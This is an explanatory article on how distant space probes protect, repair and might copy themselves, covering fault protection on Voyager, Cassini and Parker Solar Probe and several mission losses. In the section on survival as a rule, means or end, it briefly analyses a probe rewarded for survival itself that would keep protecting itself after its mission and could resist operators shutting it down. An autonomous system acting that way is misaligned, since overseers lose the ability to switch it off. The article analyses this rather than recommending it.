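# Self-preservation, self-repair and self-replication in space probes that cannot be rescued

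## Why a probe beyond rescue might be built to preserve itself

Voyager 1 is a NASA space probe, launched in 1977 to study the outer planets and now travelling through interstellar space. On 18 November 2026 it reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, according to *NASA's Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the mission. No other human-made object has gone so far. Radio travels at the speed of light, so a command takes 24 hours to reach the probe and the reply takes another 24. Suzanne Dodd, the Voyager project manager, compares this to saying hello, going home and waiting two days for a response, in NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026).

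Such a probe must already have on board whatever it needs to keep working between messages. Engineers have long built probes that detect some of their own faults and switch to spare equipment. They have also studied probes that could repair or manufacture their own parts and, on paper, probes that could build complete copies of themselves. How much of this a distant probe needs depends on how much help it can get and how it is likely to fail.

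### Limits on help from Earth

Astronauts cannot reach a distant probe to repair it. They were able to take tools and spare parts to the Hubble Space Telescope five times between 1993 and 2009 because it orbits only a few hundred kilometres above Earth. Voyager 1 is receding at about 61,000 kilometres an hour, and no existing craft could catch it to deliver a replacement computer.

That leaves radio, which is slow. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so the operators (the people on Earth who command the probe) wait about eight hours for an answer even from a probe among the outermost planets. Diagnosis also tends to take more than one exchange. The operators request a readout, study it, then send a trial command and look at the result. Two such exchanges with Voyager 1 take four days in travel time alone, and Dodd, quoted in *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026), says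 that as a result "we can't do anything fast."

The data operators receive is also out of date. When JPL engineers revived a long-dormant set of thrusters on Voyager 1 in March 2025, the probe's signal took just over 23 hours to reach Earth. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025), if the test had failed, the probe might already have been in danger by the time anyone on Earth saw the result.

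Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, note that today's probes make some decisions alone but essentially wait for orders from mission control when something new turns up. A probe sent to Alpha Centauri, a little over four light-years away, could not do this, because near its destination it would wait more than eight years for a reply. It would have to handle course corrections, maintenance and unplanned faults by itself during the flight, and then a complicated arrival in a double-star system.

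Probes also go through periods with no contact at all. An orbiter loses its link whenever the planet blocks the signal. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and hot gas from its outer atmosphere can garble transmissions, so operators hold back their commands. NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) describes one such pause, from 28 August to 7 September. Ground equipment can also limit contact. Only one antenna, a 70-metre dish in Canberra, has enough power to command the Voyagers, and NASA JPL planned to have it out of service for most of the time from May 2025 to February 2026. The dish belongs to the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of antennas for distant missions. *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* (Howell, 2026) reports that the network is under growing strain from the Artemis Moon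 programme and other missions.

The loss of MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that studied the Martian atmosphere, involved several of these limits. It fell silent in early December 2025 after passing behind Mars. A fragment of telemetry suggested that it was in safe mode, a low-activity state in which a probe is supposed to hold its power, temperature and pointing steady and wait for commands. But collectSPACE (2026) reported that it was also rotating faster than normal, and that a review board blamed this rotation for draining the batteries and cutting off communications. Mars's passage behind the Sun, which Scientific American dated from 29 December to 16 January, then interrupted the search, but this probably made little difference because the batteries had most likely drained well before it began. NASA declared the orbiter dead in June (Dunn, 2026, *NASA declares its Mars Maven spacecraft dead after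 six months of silence*). Although MAVEN was only minutes away by radio, operators could not reverse the state it got into, and being in safe mode did not save it. The board had not found the cause of the rotation by June.

### What wears a probe out

Radiation flips stored bits and degrades electronics. Hein and Baxter consider shielding an on-board computer from radiation in interstellar space one of the field's neglected problems.

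The Voyager probes get colder as they lose power. Their generators turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, and each probe loses about 4 watts a year. That leaves less electricity for heaters, and everything else on board also gives off less heat. In September 2026 engineers simultaneously swapped three devices on Voyager 1 for three lower-power ones, because only the full swap would save power and still spread heat properly around the spacecraft. Without it, NASA JPL would have had to turn off another instrument as early as summer 2027.

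One purpose of that heat is to stop the propellant from freezing. Voyager 1 fires small thrusters to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and without propellant it would lose contact even if it still had power. The supply is finite, and what remains can become hard to use because residue is building up in the fuel tubes and a diaphragm in one fuel tank is breaking up. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates the Voyagers, told Foust that power is probably one of the last concerns about how long the mission can continue.

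Old parts also fail in ways that are hard to diagnose from a distance. Two small heaters on Voyager 1 lost power in 2004, and engineers judged them unfixable until about twenty years later, when the team began to suspect that a switch was in the wrong position. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* attributes an earlier period of unreadable data to a small portion of corrupted computer memory. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the probe stopped sending data again on 14 November 2026 and that NASA was still diagnosing the problem on 27 November.

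Commands can also endanger a probe. Operators stop sending them to Mars spacecraft when the Sun is in the way, because the Sun could corrupt a command and the spacecraft might act on it. An operator's mistake can do the same damage even when the signal arrives intact. So a probe needs some protection from harmful commands, even though it receives help over the same link.

Self-protection can extend a mission only so far. According to Sky at Night Magazine, Voyager 1's signal will be too faint for NASA's antennas to detect by 2036, and nothing the probe does to its own hardware is likely to change that date by much.

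### Preserving, repairing and copying

Three abilities are easy to run together here, and the differences matter for what engineers have to build.

*Self-preservation* is behaviour that keeps a probe working or recoverable, whether it comes from fixed rules or from the probe's reasoning about its goals. *Self-repair* is restoring a lost function without hands-on help, by switching to a spare, reversing damage, or replacing or making a part. *Self-replication* is building a working copy of the whole system, including its ability to build further copies.

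Some writers define self-repair more narrowly. In the encyclopedia entry *self-repairing spacecraft*, Darling treats spare circuits as mere redundancy and reserves "self-repair" for probes that can test themselves and actively modify their own systems in flight. The wider definition has the advantage of focusing on function, since a probe that regains thrust can continue its mission whether it mended a valve or opened a different one. But it also covers machines of very different sophistication, so it helps to ask how each one restored the function.

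A probe can preserve, repair or copy itself without doing either of the other two. A probe that shuts down its instruments, turns its panels to the Sun and waits is preserving itself without repairing anything. A probe could restore a failed camera and then carry on into a dust cloud that destroys it, if its software doesn't account for the danger. A machine might build a complete duplicate while unable to replace its own worn bearing, and wear itself out in the process.

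The gap between making parts and making copies shows up in a piece of notation that Hein and Baxter take from the theory of universal constructors, machines that can build other machines from instructions:

$$I_b + M_a \to M_b$$

Machine $M_a$, given the instructions $I_b$, builds machine $M_b$. A 3D printer with a stored catalogue of spare parts fits this formula and could be very useful for repair. The printer becomes a replicator only if its catalogue includes instructions for the whole of $M_a$, with everything $M_a$ needs to work, and the new machine also receives a copy of the catalogue. Hein and Baxter make a similar distinction between types of probe. Their "Explorer" can manufacture predefined spare parts, but only their "Philosopher" can build replicas. The Philosopher also devises its own science programme and makes limited use of local materials.

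### Survival as a rule, a means or an end

Designers could get self-preserving behaviour in at least three ways.

The oldest approach is to give the probe fixed rules, such as switching to the backup thrusters if the active ones seem faulty. Voyager 1 did this in October 2026 with no instruction from Earth. Such a probe has no representation of why its survival matters, because the designers worked that out beforehand and stored only the conclusion. The weakness of this approach is that a rule covers only what somebody foresaw. Hein and Baxter make a related argument about probes that run on pre-trained software. They expect the probes' performance to approach zero as the surroundings grow less like the training data. They express this as a mathematical limit, but the limit follows from their assumption that unfamiliar surroundings yield almost no reward. The worry is reasonable, but they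 have not measured this decline in performance.

The second way is to give the probe mission goals and let it plan. In the framework that Hein and Baxter adopt, a system's performance is its expected total reward over its lifetime $T$:

$$V = E(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)$$

This sum need not include a reward for staying alive. Survival matters because a probe that stops working adds nothing more to the total. Hein and Baxter give an example in which a probe manufactures a larger aperture for its telescope. The new part shifts the probe's centre of mass, so the probe burns more fuel to compensate, which shortens its life and may reduce its total performance. A planner that predicted such a reduction would leave the telescope unchanged, and this would look like self-preservation even though the planner's only objective was to collect observations.

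Under the third approach, the designers reward survival itself, or a training process produces a system that values it. Such a probe would protect itself even when no science depended on its survival. An outside observer could find it hard to distinguish from the other two, because all three switch thrusters when the ones in use fail. They behave differently when survival conflicts with the mission.

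A small calculation with invented numbers shows where that happens. A fault appears as a probe approaches a planet it will pass only once. The flyby is worth 60 points and the science afterwards 40. If the probe carries on, it has a 0.90 chance of surviving, and it earns no points if it is lost. If it enters safe mode, its chance of surviving is 0.99, but it misses the flyby. In a second case, the same fault appears in quiet cruise, long before arrival, when all 100 points are still to come and the probe misses nothing by stopping.

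| Situation | Carry on | Enter safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flyby under way | 0.90 × (60 + 40) = 90 | 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 |
| Quiet cruise | 0.90 × 100 = 90 | 0.99 × 100 = 99 |

The probe should protect itself during cruise and take the risk at the flyby. With these values, carrying on at the flyby is the better choice until the chance of survival drops below 0.396, so the probe should continue even if it is slightly more likely to be destroyed than to survive. If the survival chances stay at their original values and the point values change instead, safe mode is better only when the flyby is worth less than about 9 of the 100 points. The assumption that losing the probe loses everything, if anything, understates the value of carrying on. If the flyby data reached Earth before the probe was lost, carrying on would score 60 + 0.90 × 40 = 96.

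A planner of the second kind would reach these answers by itself, given good estimates, but those are hard to make when a probe has just discovered a fault. Designers can get the same answers from fixed rules if they write one rule for cruise and another for critical sequences, meaning manoeuvres or observations that cannot be repeated. Operators often could not make the choice in time. A probe at Neptune waits about eight hours for an answer to a fault report, and its closest approach may be over by then.

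If the probe also earns a reward of *s* points for survival itself, safe mode at the flyby scores 0.99 × (40 + *s*) and carrying on scores 0.90 × (100 + *s*), so safe mode scores higher once *s* exceeds 560. The probe would skip its flyby only if the designers valued survival at more than five times the whole scientific mission, which suggests that a small reward for survival would do little harm in this case.

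The two probes differ at the end of the mission. When stopping loses no science, safe mode's advantage for the ordinary planner is 0.09 times the science still to come: 9 points with 100 left, 3.6 with 40 left, and zero after the last observation. For the probe with the survival reward, the advantage is 0.09 times the remaining science plus s, which never reaches zero. A probe built to survive only so that it can do science has no reason to protect itself once its work is done, but one rewarded for survival itself still does. That matters if operators want to shut the probe down at that point.

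### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well any of this works is uneven. Engineering handbooks and flight software show what designers intend a probe to do, and flight records show what probes did, but those records cover a small number of missions that differed in their hardware and in the chance events that affected them. Experiments with diagnosis software and tests of self-repairing hardware are better controlled, but they usually cover shorter times and use faults that the experimenters chose. The evidence on century-long missions and self-replicating machines comes mainly from design studies and mathematical models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions. Whether a goal-directed machine would resist being switched off can be studied through theory and tests on AI systems on the ground, but applying the results to a spacecraft requires separate justification.

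## How fault protection keeps today's probes alive

Fault protection is the on-board hardware and software that detects faults and responds without waiting for Earth. Its design is good evidence that, for most of a mission, engineers trust a probe to do fairly little alone. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of practice from the laboratory behind Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini, the main purpose is to bring the probe to a safe state after a fault. In that state it should still be able to receive commands and to remain safe for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. Engineers should automate a response only if operators cannot practically make it themselves, or if the fault needs action within those two weeks. Operators do the rest, including finding the cause and returning the probe to normal.

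JPL reports numerous cases in which a supposedly redundant system failed to switch to its backup when the main unit stopped working.

### From low voltage to safe mode

Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004, got its electricity from three plutonium-powered generators. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the planned response to a short circuit in one of them.

The power system measures the voltage and compares it with a threshold that engineers chose beforehand. It responds only after the voltage has stayed below the threshold for a set time. This delay, called a persistence filter, prevents a brief dip from triggering a response. It can also give another monitor time to catch the fault first.

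A hypothetical example shows why the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and one reading in a thousand is falsely low. If it reacted to every low reading, it would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If it waited for three low readings in a row, and the errors were independent, it would raise one about every 32 years, but it would react two seconds later to a real fault. Waiting would not help with a sensor stuck at a low value, because its errors are not independent. So where a false alarm would have severe results, such as an irreversible hardware swap, JPL requires independent detections to agree before the response starts.

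Once the low voltage has lasted long enough, the power system treats it as a fault. It must respond without the main computer, which may have lost power and be unable to run even safe mode. The power system isolates all three generators and turns off every device the probe can do without, a step known as load shedding. It then brings the voltage back under control and powers up the essential equipment. It also sets a flag for each generator so that the computer can determine what happened.

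The system response begins when the main computer is working again. Its software reads the flags, checks the generators, reconnects the healthy ones and starts safe mode. Safe mode turns off the instruments, ends the current command sequence and points the probe to keep its temperature within limits. The probe also switches to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but does not need precise pointing. It then sends operators the data they need to work out why the generator failed, since the probe does not have to do this itself.

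Other missions divide the chain differently. Deep Impact, a NASA probe that sent an impactor into a comet in 2005, had software that turned a monitor's raw "opinion" into a symptom and then into an alarm. The software tried local remedies first and limited the number of retries, according to Mobility Engineering's *Methodology for Designing Fault-Protection Software* (2006). Rules can be very short. One from Solar Probe Plus (2016), a presentation on the mission now called Parker Solar Probe, tests whether the probe is in operational mode and whether voltage times current has fallen below 350. Engineers then specify for how many seconds within a set period the condition must hold, and how many times the rule may fire.

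Safe mode gives operators time, but the trajectory can limit how much. Cassini needed three small course corrections on each loop around Saturn, and a two-week recovery could have taken it off its planned tour. Its safe-mode link also ran at only 5 bits per second. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes a new response that switched the probe to its high-gain antenna an hour after it entered safe mode, raising the rate to 1,896 bits per second.

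### When no command arrives

The command-loss timer is for a probe that is waiting for a command it cannot receive. On Cassini, the timer counted down from several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software responded as if something on board had failed, though the cause might have been a broken antenna on the ground.

Cassini would then enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for operators to get through. If they did not, it would start swapping parts of its radio system, waiting five to seven hours after each group of changes. The waits had to allow for at least two round trips of a radio signal. Morgan puts a full pass at about 5 days and 20 hours, after which the probe would switch to its other main computer and begin again. When a command arrived, the probe would stop swapping parts and keep the configuration that had worked.

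The search for contact is repair by trial and error. The software can restore contact without identifying the failed part, as long as some combination of the remaining parts works. This is the only fault response that repeats without limit, because a probe that stopped searching for contact might never regain it. Engineers make the other responses disable themselves after their last step so that a false alarm cannot trap the probe in a loop. Operators have to send even a healthy probe a command every few days to keep the timer from interrupting its work.

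### Spares and competing responses

A watchdog timer protects the computer in a similar way but usually runs for a much shorter time. Working software keeps resetting the timer. If the software freezes, the timer runs out, and separate hardware restarts the computer or gives control to another one.

A spare is useful only if the probe can switch to it. In the simplest arrangement, each unit connects to one of two sets of control electronics, so if one unit fails, the probe must switch out everything connected to the same set. Connecting a unit to both sets, called cross-strapping, lets the probe replace that unit without disturbing the others, but it creates more configurations to test. JPL also requires that a spare be able to go from off to full use without a command from Earth, and that fault responses allow for its warm-up time.

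Fault responses can conflict, so they need priorities. JPL puts the probe's critical functions first, then its performance and consumables such as propellant, then its planned activities, and finally the convenience of the operators who must recover it. Safe mode protects the hardware first, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to transmit, so a probe may go silent for a while to protect itself. Receiving comes before transmitting because operators can help a silent probe only if it can still receive commands.

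Designers also simplify the problem by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, and that any further alarm during a response is therefore a symptom of the original fault. This keeps the probe's behaviour predictable, but the probe could misclassify a second, unrelated fault that occurred before the response had finished. JPL treats recovery from overlapping faults as a goal, and only for faults that are independent of each other.

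### Stopping safely or carrying on

Safe mode is a *fail-safe* design, in which the probe stops its normal work and waits. A *fail-operational* design keeps the probe working, for example by handing control to a second computer that is already running. *Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009) includes both aims in its definition of fault management for spacecraft near Earth. Carrying on is harder because the probe needs a replacement at once and must use it correctly before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

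A probe cannot safely stop partway through some manoeuvres. To enter orbit, it has to fire its engine at the right time so that it slows down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it shuts down and waits, it flies past. During such a critical sequence, JPL reverses its usual priorities and puts completing the event before the safety of the spacecraft. Carrying on was the better choice in the previous section's flyby calculation for the same reason.

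Engineers put this into practice partly by changing which responses can run. Each response should have two on/off controls, one for the stored command sequence and one for operators or the fault-protection software. The sequence for an orbit insertion can then switch off a response if a false alarm would do more harm than the fault it guards against. Engineers can also change thresholds. JPL requires independent detections for severe actions, including cancelling a critical sequence.

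The responses that remain enabled must not stop the probe from completing the manoeuvre. Morgan distinguishes faults whose responses can run alongside a command sequence from faults that interfere with it. An interfering fault normally cancels the sequence, and operators must restart it. A critical sequence only pauses, then resumes automatically after the response. This can save an orbit insertion only if the response finishes early enough for the engine to complete the necessary burn.

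If protection is switched off, the probe may not respond to a real fault. A response may also stay off after the event, or come on when it should not. JPL's stated goal is therefore to leave monitors and responses enabled for the entire mission, except possibly during critical events.

### Parker Solar Probe: protection within seconds

Parker Solar Probe is a NASA mission to the Sun's outer atmosphere, launched in August 2018 and built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). For much of its orbit, it cannot stop and wait, because a heat shield must stay between the Sun and the body of the probe, where most components need roughly room temperature. At the closest approach planned in 2013, sunlight would be 475 times as strong as at Earth, and the probe could tilt just over two degrees before sunlight reached unprotected parts (Kubota, 2013, *Fault Management Peer Review Day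 1*).

Operators cannot help in time, because a fault report and its answer would take about 16 minutes to travel between the probe and Earth, and the 2013 plan included communication gaps of up to 34 days. APL's engineers simulated how soon sunlight would reach unprotected parts if the probe lost control of its pointing. Kubota (2013), in *Fault Management Peer Review Day 2*, reports 30 to 50 seconds for a probe that starts out facing the Sun correctly but has a lot of momentum stored in its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it. If the probe was already tilted and rotating faster than about 0.1 to 0.14 degrees a second, sunlight reached those parts in less than 5 seconds.

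The engineers set their limits accordingly. These were the preliminary values at the 2013 review, where one astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance from Earth to the Sun:

| Function to restore | Within 0.5 AU of the Sun | Farther out |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing, after a reset of the main processor | 4 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Solar-panel angle, after the same reset | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |
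| Pointing and panel angle, after safe mode starts | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Cooling, after a pump fails | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

*Parker Solar Probe Mission Briefing* (Melin, 2019) gives the requirement after launch as 5 seconds for both pointing and panel angle following a processor reset.

To meet such limits, the probe keeps three processors powered when it is near the Sun. One is in control, a second is ready to take over, and a third is there in case one of the others has already failed. The processor in control must keep signalling to a separate controller. In the 2013 design, if the signal stopped for 0.515 seconds, the controller switched control to the spare. That controller consisted of three identical circuits that voted, so one faulty circuit could not force a switch. The engineers did not count a processor reset as a failure, because they expected resets and designed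 the probe to keep its pointing through them.

*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes layered fault protection. When the probe can trace a fault to one subsystem, it responds locally and stays in operational mode. That mode has three levels, which depend on battery charge and pointing control, so the probe can often keep taking measurements. Nine more serious conditions each trigger one of three safe modes. Seven, involving heat, power or pointing, trigger the "solar array" safe mode. Repeated switching between processors triggers "standby", which stops most further switching. An expired command-loss timer triggers "Earth acquisition", in which the probe searches for contact.

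Pointing shows how the layers work together. The probe normally uses star trackers and gyroscopes. If a burst of solar particles blinds the star trackers, the gyroscopes should keep the probe pointed accurately enough for 24 hours. The solar limb sensors back up both systems. They sit in the shadow at the rear of the probe and detect sunlight only when the probe tilts too far. Kubota calls them "last ditch" protection. The 2013 design had four, but Redwire, which makes the sensors, describes seven on the finished probe.

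When a sensor first detects the Sun, the software stops relying on the star trackers, the clock and the predicted orbit, any of which might have caused the error. It turns the probe away from the side where light is getting in. The probe enters safe mode only if the tilt grows further. The 2013 design also had a software lock to reject commands to change the probe's pointing within 0.25 AU of the Sun. That goes beyond JPL's general practice, which does not require protection against operator errors.

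Even in safe mode, the probe has to keep controlling the angle of its solar panels. The panels stick out past the edge of the heat shield, and pumped water cools them. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *From Ice to Fire*, a one-degree change in the angle of one panel would require 35 percent more cooling capacity. The 2013 review found that within 0.35 AU of the Sun, no fixed panel angle would both keep the cooling system within its limits and tolerate the pointing errors a fault might cause. The planned safe mode therefore moved the panels to a low-heat position for a few minutes at most, then returned them to automatic control.

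Kubota gives a time budget for the start of this response. Detecting the fault and ordering safe mode takes about 1.8 seconds, more than half of it spent waiting for readings to reach the processor. Changing processors takes 1.5 seconds, switching to the backup electronics takes 1.3, and working out and commanding the new panel position takes 0.8. The total is 5.4 seconds, within the 10 allowed. All the heat and power faults trigger the same sequence, which keeps responses from conflicting when a single cause, such as a pointing failure, both overheats the panels and drains the battery.

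If the command-loss timer expires during a heat or power emergency, the probe deals with the emergency before trying to regain contact with Earth.

Meeting the time limit would not always have been enough. In simulations where the engineers restored control after 5 seconds, the probe always stayed in shadow if the main problem was momentum in the wheels. But if the probe was already rotating, at up to 0.19 degrees a second, sunlight reached unprotected parts 65 percent of the time. The engineers concluded that the design also had to prevent fast, unplanned turns from starting.

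Those results came from a preliminary design, and the probe has since flown many times through the region they describe. NASA's *In First for a Spacecraft, Parker Solar Probe Autonomously Manages Heat Load* reports that the probe began tilting its own panels in response to temperature in October 2018. After its record-breaking approach in December 2024, operators received a beacon on 26 December confirming that it was safe, and data from 1 January showed that it had carried out its stored commands (GPS Daily's *Parker Solar Probe reports healthy status after solar encounter*). This is good evidence that the normal control system works, but much weaker evidence for the emergency layers, which a successful pass may never use.

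### Unforeseen faults and worn parts

Engineers can write rules that respond to a fault's effects, even if they have not foreseen the fault itself. Parker's safe modes respond to conditions such as excessive heat, whatever the cause, and Jones and colleagues present this as protection against "unknown unknowns". Cassini's safe mode worked the same way in 1998, when the probe turned on a backup star sensor that was misaligned with the main one. Nobody had foreseen the problem, and the ground test facility could not model it, but the probe protected itself and people worked out the cause.

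This approach fails if no sensor registers the effect, or if the standard response does not suit the fault. MAVEN's batteries ran down even though it had apparently entered safe mode. Combinations of faults are another weak point. Parker's engineers considered how each component could fail and what would follow, taking one component at a time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses failures in combination, and the team examined pairs only in very limited cases.

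An identical backup offers little protection against a design mistake, since it contains the same mistake. Hogan recommends thorough analysis and testing before launch, or backups of a different design. Cassini had such a mistake in its receiver for Huygens, the European probe it released to land on Saturn's moon Titan. The receiver could not properly decode Huygens's signal at the planned relative speed of the two craft. Engineers discovered this in a test in 2000, during the flight to Saturn. They devised a fix that changed Cassini's trajectory to reduce the relative speed and used a spare slot in its fault-protection software to keep the receiver in a test mode that also helped.

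Operators also extend the rules as they learn. Cosmic rays kept tripping some of Cassini's 192 electronic power switches, and one such event in 2005 briefly cut off communication. Operators could not prevent the trips, so they wrote a new monitor that checked one switch each second and carried out a stored response if it had tripped. Such updates depend on a working radio link and a team on Earth that still understands the probe.

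Worn parts are harder to deal with because software changes can't repair them. The cover that protected Cassini's main engines from dust stiffened in space and opened 14 degrees less than expected. It still opened far enough for the engines to fire, and the team could do little except keep watching it. If a probe has a spare, fault protection can switch to it, but the probe then has one fewer backup for the next failure.

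## What the flight record shows about self-protection

Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 have been flying longer than any other probes still in use. In most of their recent emergencies, on-board software at best kept the probe stable and reachable from Earth while people found the fault and worked out a repair. Protective responses, or tests of them, appear to have contributed to the loss or near-loss of at least four other spacecraft.

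### Moving Voyager 1's software around a failed chip

In November 2023, Voyager 1's radio signal stayed steady but its data became unreadable. According to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*, the computer that packages the probe's readings, called the flight data subsystem, was not communicating properly with the unit that passes them to the transmitter. The probe still received and carried out commands.

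Voyager 1's engineers had lost the readings they would normally use for diagnosis, so they sent a command they called a "poke". *NASA finds clue while solving Voyager 1's communication breakdown case* explains that they wanted the computer to try different sequences in its software, in case one avoided a damaged section. On 3 March 2024, they received activity from one section of the computer that differed from the rest of the unreadable stream (NASA, 2024). They began decoding it on 7 March and found on 10 March that it contained a readout of the computer's memory, including its software code. They used the readout to confirm that part of the memory was corrupted.

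Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026) attributes the unreadable data to a single failed chip, which affected about 3 percent of the memory. No one could replace the chip, and no free space was large enough for all the code it had held, so the team split the code, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them. Readable engineering data returned on 20 April 2024, and Tangermann reports that normal science operations resumed by June.

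Engineers spent much of the five months before the first readable data finding out what was wrong with a 1970s computer that they could not inspect. The slow radio link was probably not the main cause of the delay, since a round trip took about 45 hours and five months allowed roughly 80 exchanges.

The probe contributed by staying pointed at Earth and continuing to accept commands. Its designers had also given it a computer that operators could reprogram in flight, which mattered more to the repair than any automatic response.

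### Acting before the software does

Like Cassini, Voyager 1 automatically sheds electrical load when its voltage falls too low. In 2026, operators worked to avoid triggering this response. The probe's power fell unexpectedly during a routine roll on 27 February, and NASA (2026) says that any further drop could have triggered it. The flight team would then have needed to carry out a long recovery with its own risks.

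On 17 April, the team sent commands to turn off an instrument that had measured charged particles almost without interruption since launch. Scientists and engineers had agreed years earlier on the order in which to turn off equipment, and this instrument was next. The team left its 0.5-watt motor running to improve the chance of restarting the instrument if they ever found more power.

An incident on Voyager 1 shows why they wanted to avoid the automatic response. On 16 October 2024, operators turned on a heater. The probe should have had ample power for it, but the command triggered fault protection, according to the NASA report quoted in Zimmerman's *New issue with Voyager-1*. Fault protection shut off the main transmitter, and the probe switched to a much weaker one that it had not used since 1981. On 18 October, the Deep Space Network could not detect the probe.

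Operators found the faint signal and turned the main transmitter back on. The Debrief's *Voyager 1 is back online again* dates the return of science data to mid-November, and the team still had to reset the system to synchronise the probe's three computers. The automatic response had reduced the electrical load and kept the probe reachable, as its designers intended. But the mission lost about a month of data, although engineers had expected no power shortage.

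In 2026 the team made a more ambitious attempt to stay ahead of Voyager 2's power decline by swapping several devices at once, a maneuver it nicknamed the "Big Bang". By then almost everything on board was useful for the heat it gave off. Scientific American's *NASA’s Voyager 2 survives daring ‘big bang’ maneuver* reports that the team turned off an old tape recorder and two heaters, and turned on two different heaters and a propulsion instrument.

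The main danger was that a fuel line might freeze. The original designers had not expected freezing to be a problem, so they put no temperature sensors on what are now the coldest parts of the lines. Fault protection therefore could not respond to the temperatures there, and engineers had to estimate them using models built some 25 years after launch.

The Voyager team planned the swap over several months in late 2025 and early 2026, while the Canberra dish was under repair. Voyager 2 went first because it was closer to Earth and had slightly more power to spare. It passed a power test and a thermal test in May and June, and the team made the full swap in July. Voyager 1 followed in early September.

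The swap reduced power demand by nearly 10 watts. Each probe loses about 4 watts a year, so the saving offsets a little under two and a half years of decline, which fits the team's hope of two more years of operations. NASA more cautiously expected the saving to keep Voyager 2's three remaining instruments running for at least one extra year.

### When a healthy probe points the wrong way

On 21 July 2023, operators sent Voyager 2 a planned command sequence that mistakenly turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and they lost contact with the probe. It was 19.9 billion kilometres away, so the centre of its radio beam missed Earth by almost 700 million kilometres. The probe had executed its commands as sent and nothing on board had failed, so the software had no fault to detect.

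Voyager 2 could nevertheless regain contact without a command, because its designers had programmed it to reset its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna on Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. These resets happen on fixed dates, whether or not the probe has detected an error or heard from Earth, whereas the search for contact begins only after the command-loss timer expires.

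Operators restored contact before the automatic reset was due. They first detected the probe's carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally conveys its data, which showed that it was still transmitting. They then used the powerful transmitter in Canberra to send a corrective command in a signal strong enough for the misaligned antenna to pick up. Data returned on 4 August, about 37 hours after they sent the command. The automatic reset had worked many times before and would probably have restored contact too, but more than two months later.

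A year earlier, Voyager 1 had the reverse problem. It was pointing correctly but sending back invalid data about its pointing. I-Connect007's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* describes readings from the pointing system that looked random or matched no state the system could be in. The signal had not weakened, which suggested that the antenna was still pointed at Earth, and fault protection had not reacted. Engineers later found that the pointing system was sending its data through a computer that had stopped working years before. The readings returned to normal after they commanded it to use the correct computer. Responding to the readings as if they showed a pointing error might have turned the antenna away from Earth.

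### Two silences in late 2026

The strongest recent example of Voyager 1 protecting itself is hard to interpret. The Deep Space Network failed to detect the probe at two scheduled attempts, on 18 and 19 October 2026, then found its signal on 20 October, before operators had sent any commands to deal with the problem. NASA JPL has established that one group of thrusters went offline and that the backups came on automatically. Kareem Badaruddin, the Voyager mission manager, said the team had never seen the probe do something like this.

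The record supports only the conclusion that the probe changed thrusters and became reachable again without help from Earth. NASA had not established why the signal was lost when it reported these events. The thrusters may have failed and let the antenna drift off Earth until the backups pointed it back, which would fit the known facts. The protective response may also have contributed to the silence, because it pauses normal operations.

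Operators could hardly have done it sooner. The round trip took almost 48 hours, so even if they had sent a command as soon as the first attempt failed, they could not have seen the result before 20 October, when the signal returned anyway.

Contact then remained normal until 14 November, when the antenna in Canberra received a carrier signal with no data on it. According to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026), even an empty carrier can reach Earth only if the probe's antenna and transmitter work and the probe is pointing the right way, which means the pointing computer must be working too.

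The symptom resembles the 2023 failure but may have a different cause, since data could be lost in the computer that packages it, in the unit that puts it on the carrier, or between the two. Engineers were also checking whether the October silence was connected. Dodd, the project manager, told Foust that she was confident data would return before too long. NASA had not announced a cause by early December, and *Scientists Holding Their Breath* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that diagnosis "may take weeks or longer".

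The missing data includes measurements of the probe's own condition. Until the data returns, operators cannot monitor temperatures and voltages on a spacecraft that came close to a low-voltage shutdown in February.

### Protective responses that did harm

Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter that reached Mars in 1997, stopped communicating in November 2006. NASA's review board traced the loss to an operator error five months earlier. While trying to remove a mismatch between settings in the orbiter's two control computers, the team sent an update to the wrong memory address. The update corrupted two unrelated settings, one limiting how far a solar panel could turn and the other controlling where the main antenna pointed in an emergency.

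Neither error had a visible effect until 2 November, when a routine command drove the panel against its mechanical stop. The orbiter reported a series of alarms, entered a protective mode and turned to an orientation that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software cut off the charging current, as it would for an overcharged battery. The remaining battery could not support the orbiter for long, and both ran down.

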